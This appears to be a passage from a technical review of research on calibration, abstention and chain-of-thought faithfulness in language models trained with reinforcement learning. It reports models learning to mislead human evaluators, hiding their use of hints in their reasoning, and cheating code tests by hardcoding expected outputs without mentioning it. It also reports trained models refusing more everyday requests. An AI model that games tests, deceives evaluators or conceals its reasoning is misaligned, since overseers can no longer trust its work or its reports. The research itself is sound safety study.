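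Ma and colleagues argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. Correct answers tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But their proof ignores the accompanying rise in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% without changing those two confidence levels, average confidence rises to 0.91, and the gap shrinks to 0.31.

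The gap between average confidence and accuracy always shrinks in this way if the confidence attached to each answer stays the same. Average confidence rises by the gain in accuracy multiplied by the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, and that difference cannot exceed 1. The damage to calibration must therefore have another cause, such as training that also makes the model more confident in its wrong answers.

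### Whether accuracy survives a reward for calibration

Damani and colleagues then trained the same model with their joint reward for correctness and calibration, described in the previous section. On HotpotQA, ECE fell to 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%, less than a point below ordinary RLVR. On the other six question sets, the joint reward did better on both metrics, with 56.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.21. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the joint reward gave 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 without it.

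The model trained with the joint reward also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the ordinary RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis, but its ECE on HotpotQA improved only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the jointly trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

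A developer can also keep the RLVR model unchanged and train a second model to predict whether its answers are right. The best predictor had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other questions, nearly as good as with the joint reward. But this approach requires running two large models instead of one.

Calibration and accuracy did give opposite rankings for one variant. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions accompanied by uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. On questions outside mathematics, this version was better calibrated than the one trained with the joint reward alone (an ECE of 0.18 compared with 0.25) but less accurate (43.8% compared with 50.9%). It was also less accurate than the untrained base model (47.8%). Both versions had the same reward, so the loss of accuracy came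 from the fine-tuning. Damani and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities.

Ma and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about the joint reward. In their mathematics tests, the model trained with it scored 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for the GRPO model. However, the GRPO model's accuracy dropped to 57.4% when they asked it to state its confidence, as the jointly trained model always does. Most of the gap therefore comes from asking for a confidence statement rather than from the reward.

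The remaining difference varies across the five test sets. The jointly trained model did better than GRPO on three and worse on the two from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems it scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, a gap of about two problems. A study by He and colleagues also compared the two rewards on eight benchmarks, using newer models of two sizes. The next table lists all six comparisons. For the mathematics tests of Ma and colleagues, it uses GRPO's accuracy from the runs in which the model stated its confidence.

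| Experiment | Model | Correctness reward | Joint reward | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, programming | Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
| He and colleagues, eight benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | −0.8 |
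| He and colleagues, eight benchmarks | Qwen3-30B | 64.0% | 64.2% | +0.3 |

In five of the six comparisons, all except programming, the joint reward changed accuracy by less than a point, a small change compared with the improvement in calibration. The two research groups that tested the joint reward as a rival to their own methods had no incentive to make it look good, so the small differences they found in mathematics and general tests are more convincing. But all the models come from the Qwen family and the largest has 30 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the biggest commercial models.

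Ma and colleagues propose a way to avoid even this small trade-off. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for a correct answer adjusts only the probabilities of the words in the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward adjusts only those of the confidence statement. The same network still produces both parts, but a poor confidence statement no longer lowers the reward for the reasoning before it.

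The confidence reward compares the model's stated confidence with a target that combines whether this particular answer was right with the share of sampled answers in the group that were right. If six of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group share is a steadier guide than a single success or failure, while the result of each answer trains the model to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

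In the mathematics tests, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy at 60.8% and was slightly better calibrated than the joint reward, with an ECE of 0.128 compared with 0.139. In programming, it reached 51.5% accuracy, also matching GRPO, and cut ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. When Ma and colleagues kept the same rewards but stopped applying them to separate parts of the response, accuracy in mathematics fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Separating the rewards therefore seems to help in practice, although the theory offered for it is weak.

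DCPO has its own flaw, because it penalizes the absolute rather than the squared distance from the target. In the example with six right answers out of eight, a model that cannot tell which of its answers are right would do best by always reporting 0.875 confidence, although its chance of being right is 0.75. With a squared penalty, the best report would be 0.75.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, train a model without a calibration reward. After the model writes an answer, they ask it to predict whether the answer will pass the check. If the prediction is wrong, that answer counts for more in the next training update. They tested this on Olmo 3 7B with science questions. By the end of training, 20.9% of the answers the model expected to pass failed, compared with 34.2% under the ordinary method. Average accuracy over the run was 65.7%, compared with 63.0% under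 the ordinary method.

Much of that improvement did not depend on the predictions. Giving extra weight to every failed answer, whatever the model had predicted, lowered the failure rate among expected successes to 25.0%, with accuracy at 65.1%. On a second task, which involved using software tools, this simpler rule barely helped. But giving extra weight to randomly chosen answers cut the rate from 40.7% to 36.3%, while the best setting of the full method reached 33.6%.

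The failure rate among expected successes can also be misleadingly low when a model rarely predicts success. In a test with longer conversations, a strong setting of the method cut the rate to 2.5%, the lowest for that base method, but the model predicted failure almost every time.

### When reasoning models stop declining

A model can also become less trustworthy by answering questions that it used to decline. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this on factual questions with three groups of models, including "distilled" models trained by SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They calculated accuracy and ECE only on questions that all the compared models had attempted, so that extra attempts would not distort the comparison.

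| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled (SFT) | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
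| DeepSeek-V3, instruction-tuned | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning RL | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

At 14 billion parameters, the reasoning models attempted about 1,030 more questions than the instruction-tuned model. They were less accurate and less well calibrated on the questions that both types of model attempted. They might still rank higher on a leaderboard that counts correct answers across all questions, because they guess more often. Tu and colleagues describe accuracy on the newly attempted questions as modest. If one in twenty of those answers were right, a reasoning model would gain about 50 correct answers and make about 980 false statements.

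Reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation. The distilled 14B model, which had only learned to imitate written reasoning, left 102 questions unattempted, almost as many as the model trained with reinforcement learning. The pattern was similar at 32 billion parameters, except that accuracy on the shared questions hardly changed. Replacing RLVR with SFT on a reasoning model's output would therefore probably not restore the abstentions.

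DeepSeek-R1 also declined far fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it had better accuracy and ECE. Higher accuracy explains only part of the better ECE. If both models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 77% for V3 and 66% for R1. By the same calculation, distillation raised the 14B model's average confidence from about 72% to 80%. Reasoning training can thus reduce abstention without making a model more overconfident on the questions it already answered.

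The DeepSeek pair does not show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement, because V3 and R1 differ in more than one training step. DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, using both SFT and reinforcement learning, while the V3 in the table had been through its own post-training. Both models are also much larger than the Qwen models, so size could explain why their outcome differs from Qwen's, and there is only one such pair. A clean experiment would start from one model, change only the reward and repeat the training several times. The count of unattempted questions also includes any response from which the researchers could not extract an answer, and some of these may be formatting failures rather than abstentions.

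R1 ranks above V3 on accuracy and calibration but below it on abstention, another safety-relevant metric. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested both models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. R1 was slightly more accurate on the answerable ones (78.6% compared with 77.8%), but V3 declined more of the unanswerable ones (58.4% compared with 52.2%). On a second benchmark, R1 led on accuracy by 83.4% to 77.5%, and V3 led on abstention by 31.2% to 9.1%.

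Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with no known answer, missing information, false premises or outdated facts. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Models often fail at mathematics problems by inventing information the question leaves out. Liang and colleagues give the example of a problem that defines *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A model may make up a value for *y* and calculate an answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that models trained with reinforcement learning tend to do this. They also built a large dataset that includes unanswerable mathematics problems, and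 other researchers now use it for training.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but do not decline the unsolvable ones. If so, developers may be able to train a model to abstain well without making it more capable, just by rewarding it for acting on what it already represents.

### Training models to abstain

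Liang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples, some showing how to decline a question and explain what is missing. They then used GRPO on problems of which about 30% were unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 for writing "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identified what was missing. On an answerable problem, it earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. (All versions could also earn a point for correct formatting.)

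The results show both a success and a conflict, depending on the baseline.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
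| SFT only, with extra examples | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% |

Compared with the original model, the full method improved accuracy by more than eight points and raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%. Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance on answerable questions. But the same training without unanswerable questions gave 67.5% accuracy, so including them lowered accuracy by about ten points. The version trained without them almost never abstained, so accuracy and abstention rank the two versions in opposite orders. All four trained versions are on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and abstention.

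The ten-point drop in accuracy comes mainly from declining too often, and does not mean that the model got worse at mathematics or at recalling facts. The full method declined about a fifth of the answerable questions, but when it did answer, it was right 71.9% of the time, compared with about 68% for the version trained without unanswerable questions. These two figures do not show which version is more capable, because the full method may have declined the harder questions. Removing the penalty for needless abstention raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 82.4% but cut accuracy to 46.1%.

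He and colleagues avoided most of this loss in accuracy by letting the user set how confident the model must be to answer. Their model, described in the previous section, is given a required confidence level in each question and abstains if it is unlikely to meet it. With the level set to zero, so that the model was supposed to answer everything, it was about as accurate as a model trained with ordinary RLVR. Across eight benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for ordinary RLVR. At 30 billion parameters, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

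They also scored each model at ten confidence levels from 0 to 0.9. At level *t*, a correct answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong answer lost *t*, and abstaining scored zero. The model trained with the joint reward abstained whenever its stated confidence was below *t*. At 30 billion parameters, the user-set method averaged 0.261 over all questions, compared with 0.236 for the joint reward and 0.195 for ordinary RLVR. At 4 billion, the joint reward averaged 0.235, the user-set method 0.214 and RLVR 0.167. Both ways of training for uncertainty beat ordinary RLVR at both sizes, but neither was consistently better than the other.

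All three methods did badly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the 30B model trained to follow confidence levels was right only 8.3% of the time when it had to answer. Across the ten levels, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as ordinary RLVR. The researchers had trained it on mathematics and on HotpotQA, where being able to answer usually depends on whether the prompt contains the relevant facts. What it learned there about when to abstain seems to have carried over poorly to facts it had to remember.

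### Training on approval and training on honesty

Rewards based on human approval may encourage a model to mislead people by making wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about a text and programming tasks. They trained models on an imperfect reward that stood in for human judgment, then had people evaluate the results. The models learned to persuade the evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

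For comparison, the researchers trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions about a text, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators more often said they were unsure. A developer who chose between training methods by human approval could therefore pick a model that is wrong more often. The experiment does not establish that the models were dishonest in the strict sense, because a model may represent a persuasive wrong answer as true.

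*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether directly rewarding honesty and related traits would reduce capability. The researchers wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and willingness to accept correction. A language model then generated realistic conversations that made these traits hard to maintain. In one, a student who has lost the data from an experiment asks for something honest to hand in within 45 minutes. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the response.

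The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The baseline received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training data with the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and helpfulness in areas such as health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The 44 included the MASK honesty benchmark. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

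Capability scores did not fall.

| Test | Baseline | With 5% trait training |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering were statistically significant, but the other two could be due to chance. The seven-point gain in software engineering is surprising for training on conversations about honesty and caution, and Jagadeesh and colleagues do not explain it. Their error estimates cover variation between test samples, not between training runs, so part of the difference may come from luck in a single run. The results are still good evidence that this kind of training need not reduce capability, but weaker evidence that it increases capability.

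Two further experiments help identify the cause of the safety gains. In one, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, so the gains depended on the reward, not just on the new conversations. In the other, they used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks, for example, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This suggests that the model learned something more general than how to answer the kinds of questions it practiced.

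The training also made the model refuse more often, which the capability tests did not detect. The share of responses that a grader classed as refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests, where refusing is sometimes right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary conversations, where it usually is not. Refusals do not account for most of the improvement, since the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered. But a developer who checked only accuracy and honesty would not notice the increase in refusals of everyday requests.

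## Experiments on the faithfulness of written reasoning

Experiments test faithfulness indirectly, so two studies of the same training method may seem to conflict when they only tested different things.

### GRPO against DPO

Mohammadi and colleagues compared GRPO and DPO at four model sizes and found opposite rankings at the smallest. They trained the DPO models on about 1,200 pairs of answers and the GRPO models on a similar number of problems, then tested all eight models on the same 200 questions.

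With so few questions, luck can move accuracy by several points. If two models have accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and their results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{200}}$$

| Model size | DPO accuracy | GRPO accuracy | GRPO's lead in points | Standard error in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
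| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% | −6.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% | −11.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% | +28.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% | +1.5 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

A gap of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance. By that standard, DPO is ahead at 3 billion parameters, GRPO is ahead at 7 billion, and neither is clearly ahead at the other two sizes. Oddly, both methods did much worse at 3 billion than at 1.5 billion. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to using the same training settings at every size, so the 3-billion result is probably weak evidence about the methods themselves.

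The formula may overstate the error, since both models answered the same questions. At 1.5 billion parameters, the DPO model got 63 right and the GRPO model got 50. That gap of 13 would be statistically significant if there were fewer than 44 questions that only one model got right. If the two models' results were independent, there would be about 81 such questions. Mohammadi and colleagues do not report how many there were.

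They measure faithfulness with two scores. The first is entailment, which is whether the reasoning implies a reference explanation. The second is a larger model's rating of the reasoning on a five-point scale, which they convert to a range from 0 to 1. They give no standard errors for either score, but a score between 0 and 1 with mean *m* has a variance of at most *m*(1 − *m*), so the formula above also gives an upper limit on these standard errors.

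At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.163 higher than DPO on entailment, a gap of at least 3.4 standard errors. DPO led on the judge's score, 0.134 to 0.120, a difference of about a twentieth of a point on the five-point scale. At 14 billion, GRPO led on both measures, with 0.491 to 0.314 on entailment and 0.748 to 0.576 on the judge's score, and both gaps are at least 3.6 standard errors. At 3 billion, where DPO was clearly more accurate, GRPO led on entailment by only 0.047 (0.197 to 0.150), which could be chance.

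So there is no model size at which accuracy favors one method, entailment favors the other, and both gaps clearly exceed noise. The firmest result is at 14 billion parameters, where the two methods were about equally accurate and GRPO did better on both of the other scores, but it rests on one training run per method. The comparison also has no untrained baseline, so the difference could come from GRPO improving the reasoning or from DPO damaging it.

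Neither score measures faithfulness as defined here. Suppose a model recognizes a familiar problem, recalls the answer and then writes out a textbook solution. Its reasoning would imply the reference explanation and the judge would rate it highly, even though the model didn't use that reasoning to reach the answer. A model that made a mistake, wrote it down and followed it to a wrong answer would be faithful but would probably score badly on both. GRPO improved the quality of the explanations at 14 billion parameters, but these scores don't show whether it made them more faithful.

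### What rewarding correct answers does to the reasoning

Other experiments test the link between reasoning and answer more directly. In its review of earlier work, *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) lists several that found a weaker link after post-training. Three studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on the task and the test.

Written reasoning should at least reach the same conclusion as the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images, on counting and spatial relations. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small reward for correct formatting. Another language model judged whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. As training went on, accuracy rose and agreement generally fell. For example, a model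 might choose the correct option after reasoning that supports the opposite one.

The judging seems reliable, since all three judge models gave the same verdict in 89% to 94% of cases. Training results varied so much between random seeds that the seed sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data, so any single run is weak evidence of how large the decline is. The test is also lenient, because reasoning can agree with an answer without having helped produce it.

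Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether the model uses its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after *k* of its *T* tokens (words or parts of words), forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* of the answer it would have given after the full reasoning. Their score for causal importance is the average distance between this probability and its final value *p<sub>T</sub>*:

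$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model assigns its answer a probability of 90% from before the reasoning starts until it ends, the score is zero. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% from then on, the score is about 0.18, using natural logarithms.

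A second score, sufficiency, measures whether another model can work out an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have the other model answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the two answers match.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. The results were mixed, with causal importance falling on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Accuracy gains did not correlate significantly with changes in causal importance. They did correlate with changes in sufficiency, but mainly because sufficiency rose on the few puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the puzzles with smaller gains.

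A further experiment, in which the researchers trained the model again without letting it write any reasoning, helps explain the declines. On puzzles where both faithfulness scores had ended up low, the model that answered directly was on average about five points more accurate than the one trained to reason. On the other puzzles, the reasoning model was 18 points ahead. The reasoning model had apparently learned to solve the first group without reasoning, and still wrote the text mostly because the format required it. Anyone reading that text to oversee the model would learn little from it, though a low score on such a puzzle doesn't mean the model was hiding how it worked.

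Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, looked at the links between steps. They had a capable language model mark which earlier steps each step logically needs. Then they measured how strongly the trained model's prediction of each step depended on those supporting steps (*D*<sub>2</sub>) and how strongly on the rest of the earlier reasoning (*D*<sub>1</sub>). The unfaithfulness score is the share of dependence that the logic of the text does not account for:

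$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model answers each training problem, and they fine-tune it only on the responses with correct answers. This also selects reasoning purely by the final answer, though it is not reinforcement learning. A "joint-aware" version first deletes steps that don't lead to the answer, then also trains the model to predict each step from its supporting steps alone.

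| Training | Accuracy, MATH | Unfaithfulness, MATH | Accuracy, Omni-MATH-2 | Unfaithfulness, Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 75.7% | 17.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
| Standard | 78.2% | 19.8% | 35.9% | 22.1% |
| Joint-aware | 78.8% | 18.3% | 35.9% | 20.9% |

On MATH, standard training raised accuracy by 2.5 points but also raised unfaithfulness by 2.5 points (2.9 standard errors), so the two metrics disagree about whether it is better than no training. Standard training did not change unfaithfulness on the harder problems of Omni-MATH-2. Joint-aware training matched or beat standard training on every measure, but its advantage in faithfulness was only 1.7 standard errors on MATH and 1.2 on Omni-MATH-2. Most of that advantage may come from deleting superfluous steps, because a version without the deletions scored 19.7% on MATH, almost the same as standard training.

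The score in the table also misses an important kind of unfaithfulness. In a check on a larger model, Liu and colleagues supplied an answer, told the model that an expert considered it correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The score for the final step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, as it should, but the score for the whole response, which the table reports, went from 17.7% to 17.2%. A training method that taught a model to use such hints secretly might therefore not score any worse in the table.

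### The claim of a 10- to 14-point loss

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) state that standard RLVR reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while maintaining accuracy. They cite an experiment from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven areas, from programming to law.

Each problem comes with a piece of plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Han and colleagues insert it at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

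- Its reasoning and answer agree, both with and without the flawed text, or it openly explains any change of mind.
- The flawed text changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

A common failure is silent correction, in which the model continues from the flawed reasoning and then gives a different answer without explaining why.

Han and colleagues tested different released versions of two 7-billion-parameter models and obtained these faithfulness scores:

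| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| RL only | 58.7% | not tested |
| SFT, then RL | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty correctly quote the drops from SFT alone to SFT followed by RL, which are 13.7 and 10.5 points. Each score comes from several thousand problems, so the sampling error of each drop is only about one point. But their general statement about RLVR goes beyond the evidence. The figures cover two small models, and in the one case where the developer applied RL directly to the base model, faithfulness hardly changed. Han and colleagues write that accuracy can hold up while faithfulness falls, but their comparison of these versions includes no accuracy scores, so it can't show that accuracy held up.

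The benchmark's definition may also exaggerate the loss. Under a literal reading of the second condition, a model fails if it notices the planted error, points it out and returns to its original answer, because the answer hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning that made a model better at catching mistakes could therefore lower its score. This probably explains only a small part of the drop, because across the 12 models in the main test, most failures came from contradictions after the flawed text, and a lack of influence was a secondary cause.

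Yu and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of training had the opposite effect. They took eight puzzles on which RLVR alone had left causal importance and sufficiency near zero, and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out, before applying RLVR. Fine-tuning on 64 examples raised causal importance after RLVR from 0.05 to about 0.4, and sufficiency from less than 0.1 to about 0.65. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The o3-mini examples explained each step as if to a student, so the content of the SFT data may matter more than whether SFT comes first.

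Basu and Chakraborty's own measurements seem to contradict the claim they cite. They deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. By this test, the models they class as trained by reinforcement learning were the most faithful of the 16 tested. On school mathematics, deleting a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 4% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model.

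This evidence is weaker than it looks. On a sentiment test with two possible answers, o4-mini recovered its original answer from a single sentence of its reasoning 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would have recovered it half the time. The test probably often failed to get a usable answer from the model and counted that as a change. The two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were distilled, which means they learned by SFT, so their high scores are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. The comparison also mixes models from different developers, whereas Han and colleagues at least compared versions within one family.

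### Rewarding faithfulness as well as correctness

If rewarding only the answer can weaken the reasoning, a developer might add a reward for faithfulness. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two rewards interfered with each other. The faithfulness reward is based on the idea that other models should be able to follow faithful reasoning to the same answer. A speaker model writes its reasoning and answer. The researchers cut the reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and give the reasoning up to each cut to three listener models, which continue from there. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

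They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 questions and tested it on four other sets of reasoning problems. They used three measures of faithfulness. The first was how often the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The other two came from cutting the reasoning short and from inserting mistakes into it, and a higher score on these means that the answers depend more on the reasoning. The table gives averages over the four sets.

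| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | Hints acknowledged | Cutting score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both, in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Both, in separate stages | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |
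| Acknowledging hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |

Between training for correct answers and training for listener agreement, the method that scored higher on accuracy scored lower on all three faithfulness measures. Combining the two goals in one reward gave the benefits of neither method. During the combined training, the listener reward rose slowly and the correctness reward stalled.

Training for the two objectives in separate stages worked much better. The first stage trained the speaker on listener agreement with GRPO. The second fine-tuned a small set of additional weights on correct answers alone, without training on the reasoning text. The result beat the original model on all four averages. It was still one point less accurate than training for correct answers only, so the safety-relevant and capability metrics still rank those two methods in opposite order. Three of the four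 test sets have 250 questions or fewer, but the same pattern holds on the largest, which has 3,259. Accuracy on that set was 32.6% for the original model, 35.7% for the separate stages and 38.3% for correctness training.

The cutting score is based on accuracy at each cut, so a model that often answers wrongly can look as if it depends heavily on its reasoning. The original model's cutting scores were 0.58 and 0.52 on the two sets where it was least accurate, and 0.33 and 0.28 on the other two. This effect may inflate the score for listener training, which lowered accuracy, but it can't explain the improvement from the separate stages, which raised accuracy.

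Yu and colleagues added a reward for either causal importance or sufficiency to the usual reward for a correct answer, and accuracy stayed at about the level of ordinary RLVR. Training on either score generally improved the other. They also checked whether the model earned the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning. There was still a gain in sufficiency after they removed paraphrases of the question.

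The reward weights may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Sivakumaran and colleagues' formula gives up to nine points for agreement across three listeners and three cuts, but only three for a correct answer. The reward can therefore favor wrong answers that are easy to follow. For example, a wrong answer that every listener reproduces at every cut earns nine points, one more than a correct answer reproduced five times out of nine. Yu and colleagues gave one point each for a correct answer and fully sufficient reasoning. They chose this weighting because, of those they tried, it gave the best balance without reducing accuracy, so other weights may well have done worse.

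The two studies also differ in model size and test tasks. Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model with no previous RLVR, and its accuracy on some puzzles could rise by tens of points. Sivakumaran and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on benchmarks it had not trained on, where even correctness training added less than three points. A small loss of accuracy is easier to see when the possible gain is also small. Running the listener experiment with a much larger reward for correct answers would show whether the conflict comes from the reward weights or from something more fundamental.

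Zhao and colleagues tried a stricter combination on their image model, giving credit for a correct answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. This helped keep the two consistent. But when they combined it with training meant to improve robustness, in which some questions included helpful or misleading captions and openings for the reasoning, the model learned to follow the helpful ones, which was an easy way to be both correct and consistent. It did not learn to tell helpful text from misleading text.

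*FaithRL* (2026) rewards individual reasoning steps and reports both more correct answers and fewer hallucinations. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, it got 84.3% of answers correct, 3.6 points more than GRPO, and its hallucination rate was 9.8%, 6.3 points lower. These main results measure correctness without testing whether the reasoning produced the answer, so despite the method's name they are better evidence about false statements than about faithfulness.

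A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and alter how the model learns from it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* changed the step in which GRPO updates the model's weights, so that only the written reasoning contributes directly to the update. This makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut from the question straight to the answer. The paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and later tested it with wrong hints. The modified update matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy without hints throughout training, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. But with ordinary GRPO, the model's reasoning revealed the influence of a hint less and less often as training went on. With the modified update, the hint's value still appeared in about 90% of the responses that followed the hint.

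The same method had a similar effect on programming. The researchers rewarded a smaller model for repairing code to pass a set of visible tests. With or without the modified update, the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. The model almost never mentioned the trick in its reasoning after ordinary training, but often did after the modified training. A developer could not have determined from either test score which model was easier to monitor.

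### When one faithfulness measure improves and another does not

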